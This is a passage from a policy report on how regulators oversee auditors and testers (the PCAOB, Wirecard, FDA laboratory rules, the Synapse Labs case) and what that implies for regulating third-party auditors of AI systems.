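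India has since adopted random assignment in national rules for environmental audits, although one of the rules still refers to audits assigned by the company behind a project. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, allow the government to suspend or ban auditors who falsify or conceal facts. They require an agency to monitor auditors' performance but do not say what share of audits it should back-check, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of openness could damage the auditors' credibility.

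Under a scheme South Korea introduced in 2019, a company chooses its own financial auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found that the scheme was associated with better financial reporting, including less smoothing of profits from year to year, although not every study has found an improvement.

It has also been expensive. The average audit fee for listed companies rose by 82% between 2017 and 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act*. Some of the increase probably paid for extra work, because the same reform set standard hours for audits. But a client that cannot refuse an auditor has little power to negotiate, which is a good reason to fix the fee as well, as the Gujarat experiment did.

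Compulsory rotation interferes least with the client's choice. FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014) describes a rule requiring listed companies, banks and insurers to change auditors after ten years. They can extend this to 20 years by inviting bids for the work, or to 24 if more than one firm does the audit. An auditor with nine years left still has a lot of business to protect, and a reputation for leniency can help it win the next client. False reports were still common in Gujarat, where the limit was only three years.

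Research on rotation in accounting is divided. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* found no extra benefit from changing the audit firm when companies already had to change the lead partner. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found that in Europe a new firm brought a fresh look, while a new partner did less. The first study used companies' earnings figures and investors' reactions to them, whereas Federsel examined which matters the auditors highlighted in their reports. A new firm might well ask new questions without making the accounts more accurate.

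Rotation and random assignment both need enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and Italy has more than 150,000 accountants allowed to audit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) names six private organisations that test advanced AI models: Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and VirtueAI. If a developer had recently hired three of them and a fourth had a financial tie to it, only two would be left to choose from. Rotation may not enlarge the pool. *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) reports that the number of audit firms in the EU has fallen since the reform that introduced rotation, and that the market is still highly concentrated.

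Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding every expert with a financial interest in a leading developer could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they hold. They also suggest that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays for it. Such rules are easier to introduce than assigning auditors at random, but the client can still drop a strict auditor.

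Even with a small pool of auditors, a public body could remove that threat by choosing the auditor for each company and appointing it for a single term at a fixed fee. The term should probably last several years, because a new auditor may need months to understand how a large AI developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

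## What did a regulator of financial auditors achieve?

Companies listed in the United States still choose and pay their own financial auditors. Congress largely kept that arrangement in 2002, though it moved the choice from a company's managers to a committee of its board. It also created the PCAOB, which inspects auditors' work and can punish them for doing it badly. The PCAOB's record shows some of what a regulator can do while companies still choose their own auditors.

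### How self-regulation ended

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another. The profession paid for these peer reviews, and even the largest firms had one only every three years. Critics often complained that the reviewers lacked independence and that enforcement was weak (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, 2015).

The failure of Enron, an energy-trading company, ended that system. Enron used partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In November 2001, Enron lowered its previously reported profits by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. A few weeks later, Andersen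 announced that it had passed its latest peer review, which Deloitte had conducted.

Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and given up auditing. Also in June 2002, WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had audited, admitted hiding $3.8 billion of costs. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month, almost unanimously.

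### How the PCAOB works

The Act set up the PCAOB as a non-profit corporation with a board of five. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, appoints the board's members and can remove them. It also approves the PCAOB's rules and budget.

By law, an accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a company listed in the United States, so registration works as a licence. The PCAOB also sets standards for how auditors gather evidence, control the quality of their work and stay independent of clients.

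Every year, inspectors visit the six firms that have more than 100 listed clients. They visit other firms at least once every three years. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors examined 64 of Deloitte's audits, picking 48 mainly for their risk and 12 at random. A special team chose the other four to study particular topics, such as work Deloitte had sent to offshore service centres. The inspectors read only part of the file for each audit, usually the most complex or risky part.

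When inspectors suspect a fault, they ask the audit firm to respond. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they include the fault in a draft report. The firm has 30 days to challenge the draft with the board, and can later ask the SEC to review the findings. The published version names the audit firm but not the client. The firm must do more work to support the defective audit and correct its methods in future audits.

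The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls secret for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction in that time, the PCAOB never publishes the criticisms. Otherwise it does, as it did for one firm in September 2026. This gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems, but a company choosing an auditor in the meantime does not know about them. That may be one reason Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that audit clients did not see inspection reports as valuable signals of quality.

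For serious misconduct, the PCAOB can fine a firm, bar individuals from auditing listed companies, or revoke the firm's registration. If the firm appeals to the SEC, the penalty is suspended until the SEC decides.

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokerages, with larger companies paying more. In 2026 the levy was $306 million, according to Canadian Accountant. Because the levy is compulsory, neither the auditor nor the client can punish the inspectors by withholding a fee.

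### What changed after inspections began

Gipper and colleagues tested whether investors trusted company accounts more after inspections began. They reasoned that an unexpectedly high or low profit should move a company's share price further if investors believe the figure. For each company, they took the difference between its reported yearly profit and analysts' median forecast, then measured how far the share price moved, relative to the market, over the three days around the announcement. The price movement for a given surprise is called the earnings response coefficient.

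Much else changed after Enron, so the researchers needed a comparison group. They used foreign companies whose shares traded in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. The effect of the new system is then the difference between two changes:

effect = (US after − US before) − (foreign after − foreign before)

Each term is a group's average response coefficient. The samples contained 4,289 companies with large American auditors and 579 foreign ones.

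Before inspections, a 1% earnings surprise moved the American companies' share prices by about 3.7%. The researchers' most cautious estimate is that inspections raised this to 4.4%, an increase of nearly a fifth. The effect was weak after the first, limited inspections in 2003 and clearer after the full inspections that began in 2004.

A second test used small audit firms and needed no foreign companies. Because the PCAOB took three years to inspect all the small firms, the researchers could compare clients of inspected firms with clients of firms still waiting. The response to earnings rose by about 28%. This result is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies, which left few useful observations.

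The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also required many companies to have their internal controls audited, which could alone have reassured investors. But the effect was at least as large among companies exempt from that rule. It was also no larger among Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to improve their accounts voluntarily.

The study is good evidence that investors had more confidence in audited accounts, but it did not measure whether the accounts had become more accurate. Gipper and colleagues point out that a much stricter form of peer review might also have worked, and that they did not compare the benefits with the costs. Gipper and Leuz had held research and advisory posts at the PCAOB, which did not fund the study.

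Inspections may also have raised audit quality by driving out weak auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) reports that more than 600 auditors, each with fewer than 100 listed clients, left the market after the Act. They were more likely than the auditors that stayed to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and their peer reviews and inspection reports were worse. Their former clients became more likely to receive a "going concern" warning, in which an auditor expresses doubt that a company can stay in business.

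Fargher, Jiang and Yu's *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small Auditors* found instead that, by its measures, the departing auditors were no worse than the small firms that replaced them. It measured how often clients later corrected their accounts and how far reported profits depended on managers' discretion. Both findings could be true, since an auditor who neglects the rules may still approve accurate accounts, especially if the clients are honest. But the disagreement makes it hard to know how many of the 600 were bad auditors and how many simply found the new rules too expensive.

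### Why a deficiency rate is not a rate of wrong accounts

The PCAOB's best-known statistic is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion given. The latest figures came out on 13 August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six firms that the PCAOB inspects every year:

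| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, had a combined deficiency rate of 8% in 2025. This does not mean that 8% of their clients had published wrong accounts. In one of Deloitte's three deficient audits, the auditors had not tested any controls over the prices that a consumer goods company used to record some of its sales, and had checked too small a sample in part of their work on revenue. The company's revenue figure might still have been correct.

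Inspectors often cannot tell whether a company's accounts were wrong, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public statements but not the company's books. The PCAOB did not identify an incorrect audit opinion in any of Deloitte's three cases.

The rate also differs from the share of all a firm's audits that are deficient, because inspectors deliberately select audits that seem risky. All three of Deloitte's deficient audits were among those chosen for risk, and the 12 chosen at random had no serious deficiencies. But if one in ten of Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would still include none of the deficient ones about 28% of the time.

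A low rate can also make audits look more reliable than they are. Inspectors may miss a fault in the part of the file they do not read, and a client's forged documents may deceive even a careful auditor.

Changes in the rate are hard to interpret as well. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and rose to 26% in 2022 before falling again. Auditors may have become worse and then better, but inspectors may also have changed what they looked for or how strictly they judged it. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms.

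EY attributes its improvement in 2025 to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for the Big Four. A fall as large as the one from 20% to 8% had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of arising from random variation alone.

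Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. The board dated all four firms' previous reports the same day, but this time the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, which might mean some firms challenged their drafts. Kramer admits this is speculation. The calculation also assumes that inspectors chose equally risky audits in both years, so a change in their choices could explain part of the fall. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the law keeps drafts and challenges secret.

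### Cost, concentration, paperwork and slow discipline

The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362 million, which is small compared with what companies spend on audits. Listed companies paid auditors $11 billion in 2010, according to Gerakos and Syverson's research on the audit market. The larger cost is probably the extra work auditors do to satisfy inspectors. Registration was also a burden for small firms in 2003, when the application could take more than 100 hours. Inspecting small firms less often reduces their costs, but the evidence on investors' confidence does not show that the benefits of regulation exceed what companies and auditors spend on it.

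A second worry is that regulation leaves too few auditors. The Big Four now audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market's value. The PCAOB did not create this concentration, since mergers had reduced eight large firms to five before Enron, and Andersen's collapse removed another. Most of the small firms that left could not have audited a multinational bank anyway. But concentration weakens the PCAOB's most severe penalty, because a regulator would hesitate to ban one of the Big Four. Gerakos and Syverson estimate that if another large firm disappeared, weaker competition could raise audit fees by $300 million to $500 million a year, in addition to the harm to clients that lost their preferred auditor.

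Some accounting researchers argue that inspections encourage auditors to fill files with paperwork without improving the audit. Glover, Prawitt and Taylor, whom Gipper and colleagues quote, called the PCAOB's approach "inefficient and dysfunctional". However, the response of share prices suggests that inspections changed something investors care about. Some extra paperwork is unavoidable, because an inspector cannot check work that the auditor never recorded. But auditors can falsify these records. In 2024 the SEC accused BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, of copying papers from earlier audits and changing the dates. The SEC said the firm's failures affected more than 1,500 company filings.

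Borgers also illustrates the complaint that discipline comes too slowly. PCAOB inspectors had reported serious deficiencies in the firm's audits, but the firm stayed in business until the SEC banned it. The PCAOB first disciplined a Big Four firm in December 2007, when it fined Deloitte $1 million, more than four years after the first inspections. The usual defence is that accused auditors deserve a fair hearing, and that private criticism can lead a firm to repair its methods long before a formal case ends. That defence is reasonable for an honest firm with weak methods, but slow discipline gives clients and investors little protection from a firm that invents its evidence.

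The regulator has recently taken fewer disciplinary actions. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports 37 in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and says penalties halved to about $17.6 million. The 2024 total included a single $25 million fine on KPMG's Dutch firm for cheating in training exams, so the fall in penalties is less striking than it seems.

### Wirecard and the limits of oversight

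Germany had a public overseer of auditors when Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed. Wirecard had joined the DAX, then an index of 30 leading German companies, in 2018. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade.

Wirecard said the money was in Asian bank accounts controlled by a trustee. An auditor can check such a claim by asking the bank directly. After Wirecard collapsed, the *Financial Times* reported that EY had relied for several years on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking a bank in Singapore. An inspector who read that part of EY's file closely might have noticed the missing confirmation.

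Germany's audit regulator, APAS, had existed since 2016 and could inspect and discipline EY. It began looking into the Wirecard audits only after the newspaper's allegations. Its head bought and sold Wirecard shares during that period and later lost the job. In 2023, almost three years after the collapse, APAS fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

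Wirecard shows that an oversight body with inspection powers, such as APAS, can fail to prevent a very large fraud. It is weaker evidence that such bodies are useless, because frauds that inspections deter or stop early seldom become famous. The German financial regulator, BaFin, also failed. It temporarily banned investors from increasing their bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who questioned the company.

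Germany responded by giving BaFin stronger powers to investigate companies' accounts, barring companies from keeping the same auditor for more than ten years, and raising the limits on what a careless auditor can owe in damages. A regulator that can enter a company and demand its bank records is more likely to find missing cash than one that can only read the auditor's file.

### The PCAOB's fight to survive

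The PCAOB was nearly abolished in 2025. On 22 May the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have given the PCAOB's work to the SEC within a year. Accounting Today's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects PCAOB provision in tax bill* reports that Erica Williams, who then chaired the PCAOB, argued that its work could not simply be "cut and pasted" into the SEC.

The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, decided in June that the plan was a change of policy and did not belong in a budget bill. The plan would therefore have needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority, as Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* explains, and the Senate dropped it.

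The SEC could change the PCAOB without a vote in Congress. Williams left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, and the SEC later replaced all but one of the board's members. In December the PCAOB cut its 2026 budget by 9% and its members' pay by about half. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) called the cuts the latest setbacks for a body "in limbo".

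A new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. In June the PCAOB proposed to drop some of its 2024 quality control rules, including one that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The broader standard is due to take effect on 15 December. In August the PCAOB announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

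*PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 23 November 2026) reports that the board has adopted a plan through 2030. The SEC still has to approve the budget. The PCAOB intends to modernise its standards and redesign its inspections to find bad audits faster. It will concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This directs scarce staff to cases where investors have already lost money, but it could leave fewer staff to pursue careless auditors whose clients have not yet failed.

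These changes show that a law can guarantee an oversight body's existence without protecting its leadership, budget or priorities, but they do not prove that inspections have become lenient. The body also has to prevent misconduct by its own staff, some of whom leaked inspection plans to KPMG.

### What could carry over to AI

Many of the PCAOB's methods do not depend on accounting. A law could require AI auditors to register before doing work that the law relies on, and to keep files that inspectors can read. Inspectors could select some audits based on risk and others at random, and require auditors to fix defective audits. A levy on all companies that need audits could fund the inspections.

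Other features would need to change. A year of secrecy may be reasonable while an accounting firm improves its training, but an AI developer might replace the audited system several times in that period. A public body could give AI auditors less time to fix problems, or warn their clients about serious ones immediately. If only a few firms could audit the most advanced models, it would also face the PCAOB's difficulty with the Big Four, since banning one of them might leave some developers with no suitable auditor.

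The PCAOB also had the great advantage of starting with established rules. It adopted the accounting profession's existing audit standards in 2003, and companies already kept their books under common accounting rules. Inspectors could therefore compare an auditor's work with written requirements, whereas AI auditing still has few such requirements.

Later events also help reveal bad audits of company accounts. A customer may fail to pay a bill, and a company that discovers a serious error has to correct its published figures. Researchers can count those corrections and use share prices to measure investors' trust. By contrast, an AI system may have a dangerous fault for years without causing an accident, and many of the people it harms, such as rejected job applicants, do not trade shares whose prices would reflect their loss of trust.

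Even without agreement on full standards, inspectors of AI auditors could usefully check whether an auditor ran the tests described in its report, kept the results and had the access to the system that it claimed. An auditor who copied old results and changed the dates, as the SEC accused Borgers of doing, would be guilty of misconduct even if experts disagreed about which tests were necessary.

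## What does medicines regulation teach about controlling testers?

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and works. The company pays for the tests and usually chooses who carries them out, much as an AI developer chooses and pays its auditor. The FDA inspects the laboratories and doctors who produce the evidence, and it can refuse to accept their work. This lesser-known part of its job is a closer model for regulating AI auditors than its approval of medicines. People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually have the approval role in mind and want a public body to approve AI systems before release.

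### How a medicine gets approved

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals to learn how it affects the body and which doses are poisonous. Before giving the drug to people, the company sends the FDA these results and a plan for the first trial. The trial can begin after 30 days if the FDA doesn't object and an ethics committee agrees.

Trials on people usually have three phases. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and mainly tests for side effects and safe doses. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, and researchers look for signs that it helps. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a dummy pill or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, randomly assigned to each group. The researchers state beforehand in the trial plan what they will measure, such as the number of heart attacks over two years.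 This measure is called the endpoint.

The company then applies for approval and hands over its data. The FDA's own doctors, statisticians and chemists analyse the data, and its inspectors may visit the hospitals, laboratories and factories involved. An approval covers particular uses and doses. The company must keep reporting side effects, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the drug proves too dangerous or does not work.

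A generic drug, which is a copy of an existing one, can skip most of these trials. Its maker has to show bioequivalence, meaning that the copy delivers the same amount of the active substance into the body at a similar rate. In a typical study, a few dozen volunteers take both versions at different times, and a laboratory measures how much of the drug is in their blood. The researchers divide the average for the copy by the average for the original, and calculate a 90% confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true ratio. If L and U are the lower and upper ends of that range, the copy normally passes when

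L ≥ 0.80 and U ≤ 1.25

A copy with a ratio of 0.95 and a range of 0.88 to 1.03 would pass. One with a ratio of 0.90 and a range of 0.78 to 1.04 would fail, because the true ratio could plausibly be below 0.80. The test is precise, but it depends entirely on honest measurement of blood samples, which generic makers often pay outside firms to do.

### Proposals for "an FDA for AI"

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for product approval in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He proposed a specialist federal agency that could review dangerous algorithms before they went on sale. Tutt argued that "black-box" algorithms, whose inner workings are hard to follow, resemble complex drugs, and that algorithms could cause crises like those that gave the FDA its powers.

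The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applies the idea to foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other companies build products. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared these models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers, rather than with drugs. It recommended requiring developers to get approval before releasing a foundation model, with compulsory outside audits as part of the process. Regulators would also examine the most important safety evidence themselves, and some high-risk uses would need separate approval. The institute acknowledged that the cost could favour large companies, and that a system designed for devices with narrow uses might miss some of the risks of a general-purpose model.

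The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more cautious and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It argues that FDA-style approval would work best for particular uses of AI, because nobody can list in advance all the harms that a general-purpose model might cause. It also argues that the FDA's power comes from controlling entry to the market. Drug companies study their products thoroughly because they cannot sell them otherwise, but the FDA has much less influence once a product is on sale.

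Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists drugs with cars and aeroplanes as valuable technologies that can kill many people when something goes wrong. But his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, bases its proposal mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for outside testing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make those dangers worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

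Amodei would let either a government agency or private organisations do the testing, provided that the private ones were "authorized and inspected by the government". That condition would in effect create an oversight body for AI auditors. Anthropic would have to obey these rules, but it has a stake in supporting them because it could afford the tests more easily than a small competitor. Amodei also complains in the essay that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the American and European systems, and asks for faster approval.

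David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, also objects mainly to delay. Replying to a later post by Amodei, he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his warning that models would wait in line for approval while Chinese developers faced no such limits. This is a serious objection to approving products, since an AI model that waited even a year might be out of date on release. It is a weaker objection to inspecting auditors, because an oversight body can examine their work while the systems they audited stay in use.

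### Industrial Bio-Test and the laboratory rules

The FDA began to control laboratories more closely after a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. IBT had done about 22,000 toxicity studies, more than a third of all the tests done in the country's private laboratories. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) describes IBT's methods using court testimony and internal papers from its largest customer, the chemical company Monsanto.

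In some studies, IBT was supposed to give rats a chemical for two years and record what happened to them. Loose rats got into the rooms and chewed the feet of caged rats. Some dead animals rotted too badly to be examined, and others were replaced with live ones without any note in the records. According to a laboratory assistant, the manager Paul Wright made up weights when staff had failed to weigh the animals.

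Monsanto influenced the results too. An IBT draft described one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic" (causing some tumours). A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT made the change. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto and later went back. Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses against Monsanto in lawsuits over these chemicals, but much of their evidence comes from the companies' own documents.

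In 1976 the FDA noticed inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies and started to examine the others. A federal court convicted Wright and two other former IBT officials of fraud in 1983. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved some pesticides based on IBT's data, and it reported that many of them then needed lengthy retesting.

The FDA also found poor work at other laboratories, and in December 1978 it issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules. They require a laboratory to put one scientist in charge of each study, follow a written plan and keep the original records. A separate quality assurance unit must check the work during the study. FDA inspectors can then compare the report with the original records. A laboratory does not need an FDA licence to start work, so the system relies more on catching bad laboratories than on keeping them out.

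The most severe penalty in these rules is disqualification, which the FDA's *Disqualification* sets out. Before disqualifying a laboratory, the FDA must find that it broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that milder measures have failed or probably would. The laboratory can ask for a hearing first. Unless the FDA later reinstates the laboratory, it will not accept studies begun there after disqualification as support for a product. It may also presume that earlier studies are unacceptable unless the client proves that the misconduct did not affect them. If the client fails, the FDA can use the loss of that evidence as a reason to withdraw a product's approval.

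Two smaller rules would be useful in AI auditing. If a laboratory is disqualified, its client must still send the FDA any study results it would otherwise have to submit, so it cannot use the disqualification to withhold unfavorable results. A client that removes a laboratory from a study that forms part of an application has 15 working days to tell the FDA and explain why. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could still dismiss a strict auditor, but it would have to tell the regulator and give its reasons.

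Under Good Laboratory Practice rules, the client can still choose and pay the laboratory. ENSSER, a European network of scientists, complained in a joint letter with campaign groups that the rules guarantee neither good science nor independence from industry. A laboratory can keep perfect records of a badly designed study. But the rules make it harder to fabricate data such as a rat's weight, because an inspector can ask to see the original measurement.

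### Banning doctors and convicted fraudsters

The FDA has separate rules for clinical investigators, the doctors and other researchers who run trials on people. It can disqualify those who repeatedly or deliberately break its rules or submit false information. The FDA's *Clinical Investigator Administrative Actions* (2022) explains that the process usually starts with an inspection, followed by a letter setting out the accusations. The investigator can reply in writing or at an informal meeting, accept a ban or restrictions, or ask for a hearing.

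A disqualified investigator can no longer receive experimental drugs or devices, and so cannot run trials of them. The FDA notifies the companies that used the investigator's data and checks whether their trials or products depended on it. It also publishes a list of investigators who are banned, restricted or facing proceedings, so that other companies can avoid them.

These protections can be slow. GAO's *Oversight of Clinical Investigators* (2009), a review by Congress's auditors, examined 52 disqualification cases. The shortest took 26 days, but about a third took more than two years and at least one took more than a decade. Cases generally took longer when investigators contested the accusations, and the FDA's lack of deadlines added to the delay. GAO also found that an investigator disqualified for misconduct in drug trials could go on testing medical devices. The FDA closed that gap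 three years later (Federal Register, 2012). Similarly, if each regulator kept its own list of banned AI auditors, a firm banned from auditing hiring tools could move on to medical software.

The FDA also catches only some of the misconduct. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that FDA inspectors had visited about 1% of trial sites over six years, according to Health Imaging's *Scrutinized FDA bars larger number of clinical trial investigators*. GAO noted that these visits typically came after a trial had ended, too late to protect the patients in it.

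A heavier penalty, debarment, followed a scandal over generic drugs in the late 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Seeks Ban on Generic Drugs From 2 Firms* reported that Par Pharmaceuticals had admitted bribing FDA chemists to speed up its approvals. The newspaper's *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug* described how another company, Vitarine, which was copying a blood pressure drug called Dyazide, filled its own capsules with real Dyazide before sending them for testing. The tests therefore compared Dyazide with itself.

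An outside laboratory had suspected a similar trick by a third company, Bolar, as early as 1982. According to *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*, also in the Los Angeles Times, the laboratory wrote to Bolar questioning whether the samples were genuine. Bolar sent tablets that looked genuine, the tests continued, and the FDA approved the drug. The agency learned of the letter only during its later investigation. The laboratory had told only its client, as an AI auditor normally would under a confidential contract. A duty to report suspected fraud to an oversight body would help in such cases.

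Congress responded with the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, citing "significant corruption" in the approval of generics. Anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with the development, approval or regulation of a drug now faces a permanent ban from working for the drug industry in any capacity. For some lesser offences, the FDA can impose a ban of up to five years. Companies applying for drug approval must certify that they did not use anyone who was banned.

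Debarment is rare and falls mostly on individuals. Lachman Consultants' *Debarments Continue* (2025) counted 13 between the start of 2024 and November 2025. Neither the FDA's current list for drug applications nor its list of expired debarments includes a firm. Debarment is also slow. It usually has to wait for a criminal conviction, and in more than half of the 18 cases GAO reviewed, it took at least four more years after that. One case took nearly 11. But banning individuals can stop them from doing the same work under a new company name after their firm has closed in disgrace. An oversight body for AI auditors would need that power too, because an audit firm may consist of a few experts who could easily set up another.

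### When a tester's evidence stops counting

A review by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the FDA's counterpart in Europe, shows how much damage one bad tester can do to its clients. Synapse Labs, a company in Pune, India, ran bioequivalence studies for makers of generic drugs. Inspectors found irregular data and poor records there, and in July 2023 Spain's medicines agency asked for the Europe-wide review.

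The EMA's committee examined more than 400 medicines that Synapse had tested, some on sale and others awaiting approval. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023) reports that about 35 had enough other evidence to support them. The committee recommended suspending or refusing the rest. After some companies asked for a re-examination, it removed one more medicine from that group. EMA's *Synapse* records that the European Commission made the recommendations legally binding in May 2024. To lift a suspension, a company had to provide new evidence of bioequivalence.

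The EMA acted because nobody could rely on the studies meant to show that the medicines worked. It had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. National authorities could delay a suspension for up to two years if patients had no good alternative, but the company had to supply new data within one year.

The United States was more lenient with Synapse's clients. FDA staff had found patterns in the data that pointed to falsification, and in June 2024 the agency rejected all of Synapse's studies. The FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) required companies to use a different tester to repeat any study essential to an approval. Meanwhile, the drugs stayed on the market with a lower rating, so the FDA no longer recommended that pharmacists automatically substitute them for the brand-name versions. The FDA named Synapse but said the law restricted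 it from revealing which companies were Synapse's clients.

In both places, Synapse's clients lost the use of studies they had paid for. This gives companies a reason to choose testers carefully even when they care little about honest testing. Suppose a company can save G by using a cheap or careless tester. Let q be the chance that a regulator later rejects the tester's work, and L the company's loss if that happens. The better tester is worth its price when

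q × L > G

If the cheap tester saves the company $200,000 and a suspended product would cost it $10 million in new studies and lost sales, hiring that tester loses money on average once q exceeds 2%. If the regulator lets the product stay on sale and the loss is only $2 million, the threshold rises to 10%. The American approach protects the supply of medicines but weakens the client's reason to be careful.

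American regulators were lenient well before the Synapse case. The FDA concluded that several years of studies at Cetero Research, a laboratory in Houston, might be worthless. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that about 100 approved drugs had relied at least partly on Cetero's tainted tests.

The threat of rejection has not ended false testing either. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* lists action against five testers between 2016 and 2025, most recently Raptim Research, another Indian firm. In May 2025 the FDA also announced that it would reject all data from two Chinese laboratories that tested medical devices. These cases could mean that the threat deters too few testers, or that the FDA has become better at catching fraud. They don't show how much fraud there would be without the threat. The Gujarat experiment,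 which had a comparison group, is much better evidence that checking testers changes what they report.

Rejecting evidence can also harm honest clients. A small drug company might have inspected Synapse, found nothing wrong and still lost its product. The FDA holds companies responsible for the integrity of their data, which encourages them to check their testers. But a company cannot compare a tester's results across many clients, as a regulator can.

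### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Synapse's clients suffered because they needed its studies to sell their products. AI developers in the United States need no general approval to sell a system, so most could keep selling one after its auditor turned out to be dishonest, and the White House accord would not stop them.

But a law can make an audit valuable without requiring approval of every product. New York City already forbids employers to use certain hiring tools without a recent audit. If the city could disqualify an auditor, it could also reject the auditor's existing reports, and every employer relying on them would have to commission a new audit or stop using the tool. A government department buying AI, or an insurer covering it, could likewise refuse reports from disqualified auditors.

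Disqualifying an auditor of the most advanced models would raise the same difficulty as banning one of the Big Four accounting firms. The extra time that European regulators allowed for essential medicines is a sensible precedent. A developer could keep running an important system for a limited period while another auditor repeated the work, unless there were signs of immediate danger.

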